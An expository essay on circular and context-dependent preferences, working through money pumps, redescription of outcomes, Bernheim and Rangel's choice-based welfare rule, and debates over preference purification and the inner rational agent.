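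Dread of disappointment has consequences that an observer can check. In Yudkowsky's game with the switch and the two pennies, a player who dreads disappointment can see before the die roll that, if he chooses $27,000, he has a 1% chance of surviving the roll and then losing the draw, knowing that the other setting would have paid him $24,000 for certain. If d is the disutility of that disappointment, the value of choosing $27,000 falls by 0.01d. Any d large enough to explain why he prefers a certain $24,000 is also large enough to make him prefer the $24,000 setting from the start. He therefore leaves the switch alone and pays nothing. If a player does pay the first penny, this kind of dread can't be the whole explanation of his choices.

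Another reader added a term for certainty itself to the utility of the certain $24,000, which also removes the conflict. If utility is linear in money, certainty has to be worth a little over $2,200. But a taste for certainty doesn't explain another pair of choices. Yudkowsky reports that people usually take a certain $400 over an 80% chance of $500 with a 20% chance of $300. If they instead imagine themselves $500 richer and choose between losing $100 for certain and a 20% chance of losing $200, they usually gamble. The final sums and their probabilities are the same in both cases, so a taste for certainty should favour the sure option in both. A defender could add that people like certain gains and hate certain losses, but he would then be describing the outcomes by how the experimenter worded them.

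### Who decides which differences count

Broome limits redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Filipović explains that an equivalent rule lets the observer draw any distinction but requires the person to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in such a way. Maurice has a good case under either rule, because if staying at home really is cowardly, that makes it worse.

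Broome aimed this argument at followers of David Hume. Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome said that a Humean believes no preference can be irrational on its own. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations, such as circular preferences, are irrational. Broome argued that this position is unstable because, without a limit on redescription, the ban on circular preferences forbids nothing, but any limit requires indifference between particular outcomes and so condemns particular preferences.

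Under Broome's rule, the passenger may count the pleasure of a taxi ride as part of an outcome, since enjoying a ride is a good reason to take one. He may not treat going to Berkeley instead of San Francisco as a different outcome from going to Berkeley instead of San Jose, unless he can say why it matters which city he refused. These answers seem right, but we get them from the rule only because we already have a view about what is worth caring about.

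That view is harder to apply in some cases. Filipović imagines that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly watching it after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes it rational to treat this as a different outcome, we have to know whether the feeling makes staying at home worse. We can't settle that without deciding whether Maurice is entitled to care about it. If he is, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of certain pairings shouldn't count too.

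Broome's rule also doesn't settle what the passenger's goals are, because a man can want something that it is irrational to want. If the passenger hates being in Berkeley after refusing San Jose, we may call him foolish, but an observer who ignores the hatred will misdescribe what he is trying to do.

Philip Pettit and James Dreier looked instead to what the person himself cares about. Pettit argued that people's preferences depend on the properties of their options. In Mamou's example, John wants to go to the cinema, but going would disappoint his mother, who wants his company. Going therefore has one property that attracts him and another that puts him off. An observer could likewise ask which properties of the rides attract the passenger. If he likes looking at the bay, for instance, he should also like a ferry with a better view of it. But having refused San Jose is also a property of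 being in Berkeley, and the passenger's choices are what we would expect if he responded to that property.

Dreier proposed asking about the finer ranking directly. If Maurice's finer ranking is genuine, he should prefer staying home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can't face that choice in real life, but he can imagine it. Similarly, the passenger's split ranking requires him to prefer Berkeley/San Francisco to San Jose. We can ask him to compare being in Berkeley, having given up only San Francisco, with being in San Jose. If he would still rather be in San Jose, his preferences are intransitive even with the extra labels. If he says he never cared which city he had turned down, the labels don't describe anything he wants.

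Mamou objects that the imagined choice which vindicates Maurice may be irrelevant to someone else with the same circular preferences. Mauricette prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome because she feels homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. Cowardice plays no part in her preferences, and she needn't prefer home to mountaineering under any description. Dreier's method can handle her case if we start from the reason she gives. We should divide the Rome option into Rome with homesickness and Rome without it, and ask whether she would prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home.

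Herb is a more serious problem for Dreier. As Filipović argues, Herb could easily say that he prefers Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen, and with a few more answers of this kind he would pass the test. Anyone with circular preferences could do the same. This matters less if we only want to know what Herb cares about, since he may be telling the truth about his feelings. But he loses nothing by giving these answers, and no purchase he makes can contradict them.

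Mamou thinks decision theory begins only after someone has listed everything relevant to the person. We can then use the theory to judge his preferences under that description, but we would need a separate theory to judge the description. Maurice can claim that the list includes cowardice or that it doesn't, but he can't claim both. This rules out one kind of cheating. The passenger can't tell his wife, when she complains about the fares, that he rides for pleasure, and then tell a driver who takes the scenic route that he only wanted to get to Berkeley. But as Filipović replies, Herb's complete list would include which share he turned down, so his preferences would still pass.

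Filipović would give up fine descriptions and accept that rational people sometimes have circular preferences. Outcomes would be things a person can choose or exchange regardless of what else is available, such as a week in Rome. Someone with circular preferences needn't keep switching between options, because he can stop at the first one he finds acceptable. This approach excludes Berkeley/San Francisco as an outcome for the passenger, but it doesn't force us to describe his options as cities, because he can also buy a taxi ride regardless of what else is available.

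### Rankings that no choice can reveal

Maurice could never choose between mountaineering and home-when-the-alternative-is-Rome. If someone offered him mountaineering or home, mountaineering would be the alternative, and staying at home would be cowardly. Broome called preferences that people can act on "practical preferences". He concluded, in a passage that Mamou quotes, that even a moderate Humean must allow people any pattern of practical preferences. Transitivity would still constrain Maurice's other preferences, but nobody could tell from his choices that he had violated it.

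The passenger's six relabelled cities form fifteen pairs, but he can face only the three pairs he has already chosen from. No two of those three share an outcome, so an observer could record every choice he ever makes between two cities and still not know which outcome he prefers in any of the other twelve pairs.

There may be indirect evidence of how a person ranks the alternatives. Maurice ranks staying home without cowardice above mountaineering, so an invitation to go climbing leaves him worse off, because he then has to climb or feel like a coward. He should therefore be willing to pay a small sum to prevent the invitation. A passenger who minded having refused San Jose would have the same reason to avoid taxi drivers, whereas one who just liked taxis would be glad to see them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Maurice may think that dodging an invitation is also cowardly. In that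 case he has no way to stay home without cowardice, and we again have only his word for how he ranks the alternatives.

Broome made a related point when he defended Maurice against a money pump. Suppose Maurice is about to go mountaineering. He pays to go to Rome instead, then pays again to stay at home. A trader then offers him mountaineering, and he pays a third time because turning it down would be cowardly. Broome compared this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, since the last offer takes away what Maurice has just paid for, an evening at home without cowardice. He concluded that the losses are no evidence that Maurice is irrational. Filipović answers that the trader used no force and knew nothing that Maurice didn't, so this is the kind of exploitation that consistent preferences are supposed to prevent.

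Broome seems right about Maurice, but his defence weakens the money-pump argument for transitive preferences. If preferences that are transitive under a fine description don't protect a person from a money pump, then the danger of money pumps is no reason to have them. The pump works on things people can trade, such as tickets to Rome, so it gives someone a reason to be consistent only about those.

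### Wanting the trip itself

People take road trips that end where they began without considering them failures. Someone can care about the whole course of an afternoon as well as where he is at each moment. Suppose the passenger enjoys each ride as much as he would enjoy another $40. Three rides cost him $90 and give him $120 worth of pleasure, so a money pump can't show that his choices are irrational.

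His preferences still differ from circular preferences among cities, and we can find out which he has by taking away the rides. Suppose he is standing at a ticket counter with a ticket to San Francisco. If his preferences among the cities are circular, he will pay to swap it for a ticket to Berkeley, then San Jose, then San Francisco again, without taking a ride. If he loves taxis, he will want to stop swapping and get into one. We could also ask him to pick one of the three cities to live in for the rest of his life. A taxi-lover can choose on other grounds, such as rent, but someone with circular preferences would want to exchange whichever city he picked for another.

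Such tests are necessary because preferences over whole afternoons can be as uninformative as relabelled cities. A reader of *The Allais Paradox* suggested that since people make only a finite number of decisions in a lifetime, a utility function could specify each of them independently. He admitted that nobody could work out such a function in advance, but said, correctly, that one exists. We can construct it by giving 1 to the life the person actually leads and 0 to every other life. We can't predict anything with it, though, because we have to see each choice before we can add it.

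Suppose the passenger fails these tests and does have circular preferences among the cities. It still isn't obvious that losing $90 is bad by his own standards. He thought each ride was worth its price, so he could say that he swapped $90 for three improvements. Both the loss and the improvements follow from his preferences, and it is unclear why he should change those preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements.

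Someone with inconsistent preferences may lack a settled view about whether losing money is bad. If he is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, he will trade $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, and regard himself as no worse off. If we judge by those trades, he has no more reason to make his preferences consistent than to make them less so. But people with a few inconsistent preferences generally do mind losing a dollar, and would object if someone pointed out that the trades had lost them one.

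*Rational choice*, an essay in philosophy, turns that objection into a definition: someone's choices are rational if every sequence of them leads to a result he would have accepted if he had chosen directly from all the possible results. Suppose a man prefers more glasses of wine to fewer when he compares two amounts, but wants exactly one glass when he considers every amount. A host offers him one glass, and will offer a second if he accepts. He will end up with either none or two. We can show him that something has gone wrong without telling him what he ought to want, and he would be glad if the host promised to serve him only one.

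This standard allows some circular preferences. The passenger may prefer each city to the last and still be content with several of the ways his afternoon could end. Before he sets out, we can list the possible endings for him: staying in San Francisco with $300, stopping in Berkeley with $270, stopping in San Jose with $240, or returning to San Francisco with $210. If he would accept the full circle, we have no argument against him. If he would reject it but his choices take him there anyway, they have gone against what he himself wanted.

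The list has to mention the rides, because someone who loves taxis would otherwise reject the last item as a pure loss of $90. This describes the outcomes finely, but the passenger can choose directly between whole afternoons, which he can't do with Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose. Suppose he picks the afternoon that ends in San Jose, then takes another taxi as soon as he arrives. We could say he failed to do what he wanted, but only if his choice from the list counts for more than the one he made in San Jose.

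## The view that people have true preferences and make mistakes

Many behavioural economists would say that one of the passenger's two choices, the afternoon he picked from the list or the taxi he took in San Jose, counts for more than the other. They think he has preferences about how his afternoon should go, but habit, inattention or a bad guess about the fares can make him act against them. They think policy should serve the preferences and not the errors. Behavioural welfare economics tries to tell preferences from errors, which is difficult because an economist usually has little evidence besides the choices themselves.

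### The cafeteria

The best-known example of the view comes from *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003), by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The director of a company cafeteria discovers that the order of the dishes affects what people take. Suppose that most customers take fruit when fruit comes first, but many of the same people take cake when cake comes first. She has to put the dishes in some order, so she can't avoid influencing what people take. Thaler and Sunstein said that she could choose the order she thinks best for her customers, choose at random, or maliciously try to make them as obese as possible. They doubted that anyone would recommend the second or third option. Customers who want cake can still walk past the fruit, which is why Thaler and Sunstein called their paternalism libertarian.

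*Nudge* (2008) adds that the aim is to make people better off as judged by themselves. The cafeteria director therefore needs to know what each customer would judge best. She can't infer this from what he takes, because that depends on where she put the cake. He may want fruit but reach for cake because it is closer, or want cake but take fruit because he is in a hurry. He may also have no view about which is better, in which case the director has no judgement of his to follow.

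A customer can take the wrong dish by his own standards only if preferring a dish is different from taking it. The philosopher Daniel Hausman allowed for this in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) by defining preferences as total comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank one thing above another, and total because the ranking takes into account everything the person thinks relevant, such as taste, health, price and his doctor's advice. A customer may therefore prefer fruit even if he would enjoy cake more.

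On this account, choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo could have lived with Juliet, but he drinks poison because he thinks she is dead, so his choice does not show that he prefers death to life with her. Preferences can also be mistaken, because people may rank things using false information. Hausman therefore treated preferences as evidence of what is good for people, and as reliable evidence only when those people are well informed and thinking of their own interests.

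By Hausman's definition, if the passenger ranks an afternoon at home above an afternoon in taxis, after taking into account how much he likes taxis, then getting into one is a mistake because it goes against his preference. An observer still has to find out how he ranks the two afternoons.

### Choice with frames

Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein introduced a notation for cases like the cafeteria in *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008). A is the set of options. The frame, f, is a feature of the situation that can change the choice although the economist assumes that it doesn't matter to the chooser's welfare. The order of the dishes is one example. If c(A, f) is what a customer takes from A in frame f, then a customer who takes whatever comes first has

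c({fruit, cake}, fruit first) = fruit
c({fruit, cake}, cake first) = cake.

Wording can also be a frame. *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2023) uses an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that will otherwise kill 600 people. In one group, 72% of subjects chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same programme was described as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% of another group chose it.

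Other features of a choice are harder to classify. The economist Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, suggested asking whether the feature would change if someone else made the choice on the person's behalf. A car's colour stays the same whoever picks it, so it belongs to the option. Hunger at the time of eating also belongs to the option, but hunger at the time of ordering is a frame, because someone else might order.

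By this test, the view from the taxi is part of what the passenger chooses, and the order in which drivers call out their cities is a frame. The city he turned down is also a frame, because if his wife books the trip, he hasn't turned anything down. The test therefore rules out the relabelled outcomes, such as Berkeley-instead-of-San-Francisco, that made his circular choices look consistent. But Maurice feels like a coward only when he refuses the mountain himself, so the test also excludes that feeling from the outcome, even though the feeling seems to matter to how well his day goes. Bernheim accepts that economists will draw the line in different places, and claims only that his method can be used wherever they draw it.

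### A rule for ranking the cities

That method is a rule he developed with the economist Antonio Rangel. Option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any frame. If a customer always takes whichever of fruit and cake comes first, the rule doesn't rank those two. If the customer never takes boiled cabbage when fruit or cake is available, both rank above it.

Bernheim and Rangel meant the rule to replace the search for hidden preferences. Bernheim argues that we should respect choices either because they are the best available guide to what makes people better off, or because people are entitled to decide for themselves. Neither reason requires a person to have a mental ranking of the options, so the rule also applies to someone who decides by habit or by working through a checklist.

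Bernheim gives an example with three options that fits the passenger. Suppose that we offer him every set of two or more cities and he chooses as follows:

A person chooses San Jose over Berkeley, Berkeley over San Francisco, and San Francisco over San Jose. When all three cities are available, the person chooses San Jose.

The first three choices form his usual circle. San Jose ranks above Berkeley because both are available in the first and last sets, and he takes San Jose each time. Berkeley ranks above San Francisco because both are available in the second and last sets, and he never takes San Francisco. The rule doesn't rank San Jose against San Francisco because both are available in the third and last sets, and he takes each of them once.

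The resulting ranking is not transitive, but it can't contain a circle if we know what he would choose from every set. Suppose it did, with each city ranking above the next and the last above the first. If we offered him all the cities in the circle at once, whichever he chose would rank below another available city. But under the rule, he never chooses a city when one that ranks above it is available. If we leave out his choice from all three cities, this argument no longer works, and the other three choices give us the circle again.

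San Jose is the only one of the three cities with nothing ranked above it. If only San Jose and San Francisco are available, the rule allows either, although the person choosing always picks San Francisco from that pair. Bernheim defends this with a case loosely based on an experiment about jam. A shopper chooses strawberry whenever there is just one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. We could say that buying nothing is best for him, because he does that when every flavour is available, or equally that strawberry is best, because he picks it whenever the choice is easy.

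The rule's usefulness depends on how strongly frames affect the person. Suppose a number on a billboard influences what the passenger will pay for a ride to San Jose. He will pay up to $25 after seeing a low number and $40 after a high one. Whichever number he saw, a $20 ride makes him better off than staying put, and a $50 ride makes him worse off. At $30, the rule can't rank the two options. If billboards moved his limit by only a dollar, we could usually ignore them, and Bernheim and Rangel proved in general that their rule comes close to the standard method when such effects are small. But if frames can reverse most of someone's choices, the rule will rank few of that person's options.

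### Grounds for discarding a choice

An economist who wants a fuller ranking has to leave out some of the choices. If we discard the passenger's choice of San Francisco over San Jose, the only remaining set that contains both cities is the set of all three, from which he takes San Jose. San Jose then ranks above San Francisco, and the ranking is complete:

San Jose ≻ Berkeley ≻ San Francisco.

If we instead discard his choice from all three cities, perhaps because three drivers shouting at once confused him, his remaining choices again form a circle. Whether he has a best city therefore depends on which of his choices we call a mistake.

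Bernheim would discard a choice only if there is evidence that the person misunderstood what he was choosing between. The person may have noticed only some of the options, forgotten a relevant fact, or wrongly predicted what would follow. Suppose someone chooses x when a speaker describes the options aloud and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, or an eye doctor tells us that the person was blind, we should trust the choice of x. If the passenger misread the San Jose driver's sign as San Rafael, he thought he was choosing between San Francisco and San Rafael, so his choice isn't a reliable guide to how he ranks San Francisco and San Jose.

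In 2004, Bernheim and Rangel applied the same reasoning to addiction. They argued from neuroscience that repeated drug use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards when the user meets cues he associates with the drug. If so, his choices near those cues rest on bad information, and we should judge what he wants by his choices elsewhere, such as when he commits himself in advance. Saying that he cares too much about the drug would be a different objection, because it would criticize his goals.

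Discarding a choice is much harder to justify when the person knows all the facts. A smoker may resolve on Monday not to smoke on Tuesday, and then smoke anyway. Some economists would discard Tuesday's choice on the ground that temptation distorted it. But one could instead discard Monday's, on the ground that he appreciates a cigarette properly only when he has one in front of him. Asking him which choice he stands by doesn't settle the matter, because his answer could affect Tuesday only if he gave it by Monday, when he would be as far from the cigarette as when he made the resolution. Bernheim regards the smoker's answer as one more choice, and we would need a reason to give it more weight than the others.

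We can't identify a person's true preferences by counting his choices either. An observer could treat what the person usually chooses as his true preference and the exceptions as mistakes, but what he usually chooses depends on which situations the observer counts. Suppose a smoker resolves many times before Tuesday to quit, then gives in once on the day. Most of his decisions about Tuesday's cigarette were against smoking it. But if we count only the times he had a cigarette in his hand, he usually decided to smoke.

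### Why an assumption about mistakes is always needed

An economist could try to avoid these judgements by assuming that people never make mistakes, but that is an assumption about mistakes too. In a 2008 essay, Botond Köszegi, who also worked on the smoking models, and the economist Matthew Rabin asked what we can learn about well-being from people's choices if well-being may depend on the situation as well as on the thing chosen. Bernheim, building on their essay, describes a man who must either split a prize equally with a partner or keep all of it. He splits it to avoid feeling guilty, but he might be happiest if someone else gave him the whole prize, because he would then have the money without the guilt. We could try to test this by letting him hand the decision to someone who will give him everything, but handing it over would also make him feel guilty, so he may refuse. He could therefore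 choose the equal split every time and still be better off if someone else gave him the whole prize.

Calling a choice mistaken requires an assumption of the same kind. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads four times, and a man bets on tails although a bet on heads would pay slightly more. If he cares only about money, he is making a mistake, probably because he thinks tails is due. But the bet isn't a mistake if he enjoys winning on tails enough to outweigh the smaller payout. Most of us would assume, probably correctly, that he doesn't care which side he wins on, but the bet is compatible with both explanations.

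Bernheim remarks that any pattern of behaviour, even a perfectly consistent one, has many such unconventional explanations. For example, someone might always pick the option he likes least. We reject that idea because it is absurd, not because his choices are evidence against it.

Other explanations are harder to reject. The time-inconsistent smoker, for example, counts everything after today at half its value, so he keeps resolving to stop tomorrow. Each cigarette gives him 6 units of pleasure today and, we can suppose, 10 units of harm the next day. The usual explanation is that all days really matter equally to him and that he exaggerates the importance of today. If so, each cigarette leaves him 4 units worse off overall, and smoking is the mistake.

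But suppose that the value to him of a pleasure or harm really does halve with each day of delay, and that he exaggerates the importance of everything beyond tomorrow. Tomorrow's cigarette is then worth 3 units of pleasure against 2.5 of harm, so he ought to plan to smoke it. He plans not to because he counts the harm at 5. On this explanation, he is right to smoke and mistaken in resolving to stop, even though he does exactly the same things every day as the other version of the smoker.

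Bernheim lists six explanations of this pattern, including a bargain between a part of the person that plans and a part that cares only about the present. He doubts that brain scans could show which explanation is right. A scan might show that different regions respond to immediate and delayed rewards, but it wouldn't show which response to call the person's preference and which to call a bias.

He is more optimistic about finding factual misunderstandings, because researchers can check a person's beliefs against the facts. But his criterion also depends on interpreting what the person cares about. A man who misreads a sign has a false belief, but it matters to the choice only if he cares where the taxi goes.

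### Testing for choices that could be improved

Bernheim has since helped to test whether researchers can identify mistakes in practice. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (March 2026), Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues call a choice improvable if a planner with the chooser's information and goals, but a perfect ability to optimise, would have chosen differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a shortcut may be worth taking. The passenger may be right not to spend time comparing taxi fares, but a friend who already knows the fares could still improve his choice.

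In their account, the best action x from a set of options X is the one that maximises

u(F(x)),

where F(x) gives the probabilities of everything that might follow from x, and u measures how good that prospect is by the person's own standards. There are three ways to go wrong. He may be mistaken about which options he has or what they lead to, which Bernheim and colleagues call characterisation failure. He may understand them but fail to find the best one, which is optimisation failure. Or he may judge them by some standard other than his own u.

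They doubt that anyone could prove a failure of the third kind. Suppose a researcher says people drink too much soda because they give too little weight to their health. He might show that they never think about their health although they care about it, or that they underestimate the risk of disease. Either would be a characterisation failure. But if someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the soda is worth it, the researcher has no further facts to correct them with.

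Bernheim and colleagues used small gambles to study whether two habits are preferences or errors. People tend to avoid small risks, and they usually become more willing to take the riskier of two options when the chances of both shrink, as in the Allais paradox. In the experiments, a subject might choose between $16 for certain and a 50% chance of $30, which is worth $15 on average. The certain sum was a dollar more than the gamble's average in half of these tasks and a dollar less in the other half, so someone who cared only about averages would take the certain sum half of the time. Other tasks multiplied both chances by 0.2, giving for example a 20% chance of $16 or a 10% chance of $30.

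The first test checked whether subjects understood the options. Before each choice, subjects filled in a table with the probabilities and payments. They took the certain sum 74% of the time, and took the safer option 15 percentage points less often when both chances were smaller. Only 11% of the tables contained errors, and both habits were stronger when the tables were correct. Misunderstanding the gambles therefore doesn't seem to explain either habit.

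To find out how many errors this test misses, Bernheim and colleagues also used tasks without risk. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but subjects had to work out some of the amounts from a formula, such as 0.5 × $30. The larger payment was the right choice, and subjects failed to choose it 11% of the time. They chose correctly in 97% of cases with a correct table and in 65% of cases with errors in the table. Errors in a table therefore helped identify wrong choices, but about a quarter of the wrong choices came with a correct table. Gambles are easier to get wrong than sums, so the test may miss even more errors there.

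In a second test, researchers asked people how confident they were in each choice, on the assumption that low confidence is a sign of error. When subjects rated their confidence below 50 out of 100, they had taken the safe option only 43% of the time, compared with 78% for other choices. By this test, the people who accept small risks are the ones making mistakes. But a person can be sure that a gamble is worth taking without being confident of winning. When the researchers asked 600 new subjects why they weren't fully confident, the most important reason in half of the risky choices was that the chosen option was risky. In only 22% of the risky choices did a top-rated reason suggest that subjects thought they might have decided badly.

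The third test gave the opposite answer. When subjects chose without first filling in tables, they favoured the "safe" option in the riskless tasks 64% of the time, not far below the 76% for real gambles. The researchers found a simpler explanation for this than bad arithmetic, which had seemed to account for both results. Many subjects had apparently mistaken the riskless tasks for gambles and applied their usual caution. Among other subjects, who had filled in tables, those whose tables showed this mistake chose the "safe" option 71% of the time, and the rest chose it 53% of the time, close to the half that correct arithmetic would give.

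Bernheim and colleagues conclude that the first test is too narrow, and that the other two label choices as improvable for reasons unrelated to whether they can be improved. Their evidence fits the idea that people really dislike small risks, but it doesn't establish this, because the only test that worked well also missed many errors. The riskless tasks had a right answer only because everyone agrees that the subjects would rather have more money. A similar assumption about how much risk the subjects ought to accept would settle in advance the question the experiments were meant to answer.

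### What the view has to assume

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev state the assumptions behind this kind of analysis as axioms. One is that a person's welfare ranking is the same in every context. Another, consumer sovereignty, is that in each context his choices match his welfare ranking. Together they imply that his choices are the same in every context. If a customer's choice depends on the order of the dishes, we have to give up one of these two axioms. If we keep the stable ranking and he isn't indifferent, one of his choices is a mistake. If we keep consumer sovereignty, neither choice is a mistake, but the director changes what is good for him when she moves the cake.

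We could keep both by saying that the order of the dishes matters to him, so that cake that comes first and cake that comes second are different options. But this is fine redescription again, which leaves no room for mistakes. To say that the customer made a mistake, an economist has to hold that the order doesn't matter to the customer's welfare. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev stress that this is the economist's own judgement, which the customer might not share. The customer probably would agree about the order of dishes, but Maurice would not agree that cowardice is irrelevant.

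We can call the passenger's choice of San Francisco over San Jose a mistake only if we assume that he already ranked the two cities, that the ranking didn't depend on which drivers were waiting, and that some of his other choices show it better than this one. The misread sign is good evidence against trusting this choice. We could look for more evidence by showing him his inconsistent choices and asking which he would change, as some experimenters have done with choices between gambles. But neither the sign nor his answer would show that he had a ranking before anyone asked him, and critics of behavioural welfare economics deny that people generally have one. If he had none, misreading the sign explains why he went to San Francisco, but it didn't keep him from a city he preferred.

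## The view that no rational agent lies beneath the choices

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that people often have no settled ranking of options for their choices to depart from. They accept that people want things and sometimes make mistakes, but they see no reason to assume that removing the mistakes would reveal a complete ranking that stays the same across situations.

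### A reasoner inside a faulty shell

Hausman uses the term "preference purification" for working out which preferences a person would have acted on if he had reasoned well. Infante and colleagues find it harmless in some cases. In some energy markets, for example, competing suppliers sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. We can call that a mistake because anyone can rank the tariffs by price without knowing what the customer thinks of them.

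Other cases have no such ranking. In one experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it back for. The median was $7.12. Other students, who could choose between a mug and various sums of money, valued it at only $3.12. Both groups had the same options, so it seems irrational for the wording to more than double the price, but we can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they decided in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. Today's hunger is a poor reason for choosing next week's snack, but that doesn't tell us which snack is the right choice.

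An economist who wants to purify these choices needs a ranking that stays the same in every context and is also the chooser's own. A ranking of snacks by calories would be stable, but it would be a dietician's ranking. The chooser must therefore be capable of reasoning that would produce a stable ranking if nothing interfered.

Infante and colleagues call this supposed capacity the inner rational agent, as if each of us contained a perfect reasoner inside a faulty psychological shell. Poor attention keeps information from reaching the reasoner, limited cognitive ability causes errors in its calculations, and weak self-control stops it from carrying out its decisions. The economist tries to work out what the reasoner would have done without these faults.

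Psychologists explain these choices without assuming a rational agent beneath them. A customer takes the cake at the front because he notices it more, so its attractions weigh more heavily when he decides. If the fruit is at the front, the same process leads him to take the fruit. Calling one of these patterns of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. Daniel Kahneman made the more general point in 1996 that consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

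A defender might identify the inner agent with what Kahneman called System 2, our slow, deliberate thinking, and the shell with the fast, automatic System 1. Infante and colleagues reply that slow thinking evolved later, as an addition to processes that could already guide behaviour fairly well. It may help with hard problems but be unable to rank all our options by itself. The passenger can use it to add up his fares, for example, but he can't learn from the total how much he values being in San Jose.

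The most careful attempts at purification have the same problem. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They proposed estimating how far the patient's choices overweight or underweight each probability, then replacing his weights with the true probabilities. Infante and colleagues object that the patient only chose as if he had false beliefs. If we told him that an outcome had a 1% chance and then asked how likely it was, he would say 1%.

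They allow that the doctor may still need a consistent model to decide anything, just as an economist who maps unemployment may have to assign a single address to a worker with two homes. This is a reasonable way to tidy the data, as long as the economist doesn't claim to have discovered where the worker really lives.

### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

To separate bad reasoning from unsettled preferences, Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called Joe, who chooses whichever is more prominent, cream cake or fruit. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact, but is otherwise the same as Joe, including in his feelings. If Thaler and Sunstein are right, SuperReasoner's choices show what Joe really prefers, so they should not depend on where the cake is.

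SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health, but he can't work out from these facts how much health a given amount of enjoyment is worth. Infante and colleagues suppose that his own values don't settle this either, so he can't conclude that either dish is better, all things considered. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whichever dish is at the front, and he has no contrary judgement that he would need self-control to follow. If he acts on the inclination, he breaks no rule of good reasoning, and his choices depend on the layout just as Joe's do.

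One could answer that a rational person must settle on a ranking and stick to it, because otherwise a trader could take money from him through a series of swaps, known as a money pump. Infante and colleagues point out that someone who never swaps what she has is also safe from money pumps, although what she ends up with depends on what she started with and not on any ranking. The philosopher Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, thinks SuperReasoner may nonetheless be required to pick a ranking arbitrarily and keep to it. But this wouldn't help the cafeteria director, because she can't discover an arbitrary ranking by studying Joe, and even if she could, Joe hasn't adopted it.

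The thought experiment shows that perfect reasoning needn't produce a stable ranking, but it doesn't show how often people lack one. If Joe had diabetes and was terrified of losing his sight, SuperReasoner would presumably take the fruit whichever shelf it was on.

### Joe at the mirror

Hausman replied that we can identify some purified preferences without believing in an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thought these facts are enough to show that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets, and therefore that he really prefers the fruit.

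Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answered by adding detail to the story. Their Joe always says that his health matters to him, but also that small pleasures matter and that a person can be too much of a slave to his resolutions. In the cafeteria, hungry and looking at cake, he decides that this is an occasion for spontaneity. Later, in front of a mirror and no longer hungry, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had brought too little money for cake, he might have stood in the cafeteria and regretted having to eat fruit. We can't infer his true preference from his regrets unless we already know which regret to trust. Asking him which setting brings out his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on where we ask.

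This is a good answer for the Joe they describe, but they had to change Hausman's example to get it. Another Joe might ask his friends to hide the cake and feel relieved, even when hungry, to find that the cafeteria has sold out of it. He has no opposing regrets, and it would be strange to call his preference for fruit only one mood among others. We can find out which kind of Joe he is by observing him in more situations.

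Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein as saying that it is "psychologically fine" to think choosers have antecedent preferences that bias or ignorance prevents them from satisfying. But in 2022 Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, himself objected to the use of purified preferences in *Nudge*, because behavioural economists have found that people lack a stable ranking. *The view from manywhere*, which Lecouteux co-wrote, proposes that economists stop looking for the correct judgement and instead consider how well a person can confront his different judgements with one another. Joe could do this by thinking about the mirror while he is in the cafeteria, and about the cake while he is at the mirror.

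### Repairing a person's attitudes

The philosopher Lukas Beck defines purified preferences without mentioning how anyone reasons. They are the preferences a person would have if his attitudes were consistent and otherwise differed as little as possible from his current ones. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires him to choose the fruit, and nevertheless intends to take the cake. We can make him consistent by replacing his intention to take the cake with one to take the fruit, without claiming that some part of him had already concluded that he should.

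The difficulty is that several repairs may be equally small. Joe would also be consistent if he took the cake and gave up his intention to stay healthy. The passenger prefers San Jose to Berkeley, Berkeley to San Francisco, and San Francisco to San Jose. Reversing any one of these preferences, in that order, breaks the circle:

Berkeley ≻ San Francisco ≻ San Jose
San Francisco ≻ San Jose ≻ Berkeley
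San Jose ≻ Berkeley ≻ San Francisco.

Each repair changes a single preference and puts a different city on top. The passenger's other attitudes might favour one of the three, for instance if he wants to live near his sister in San Jose. If they don't, Beck would break the tie with general knowledge about what is good for people, such as that health usually is. Thoma (2026) replies in *The precision fallacy* that an economist who does this no longer measures only what the person himself wants.

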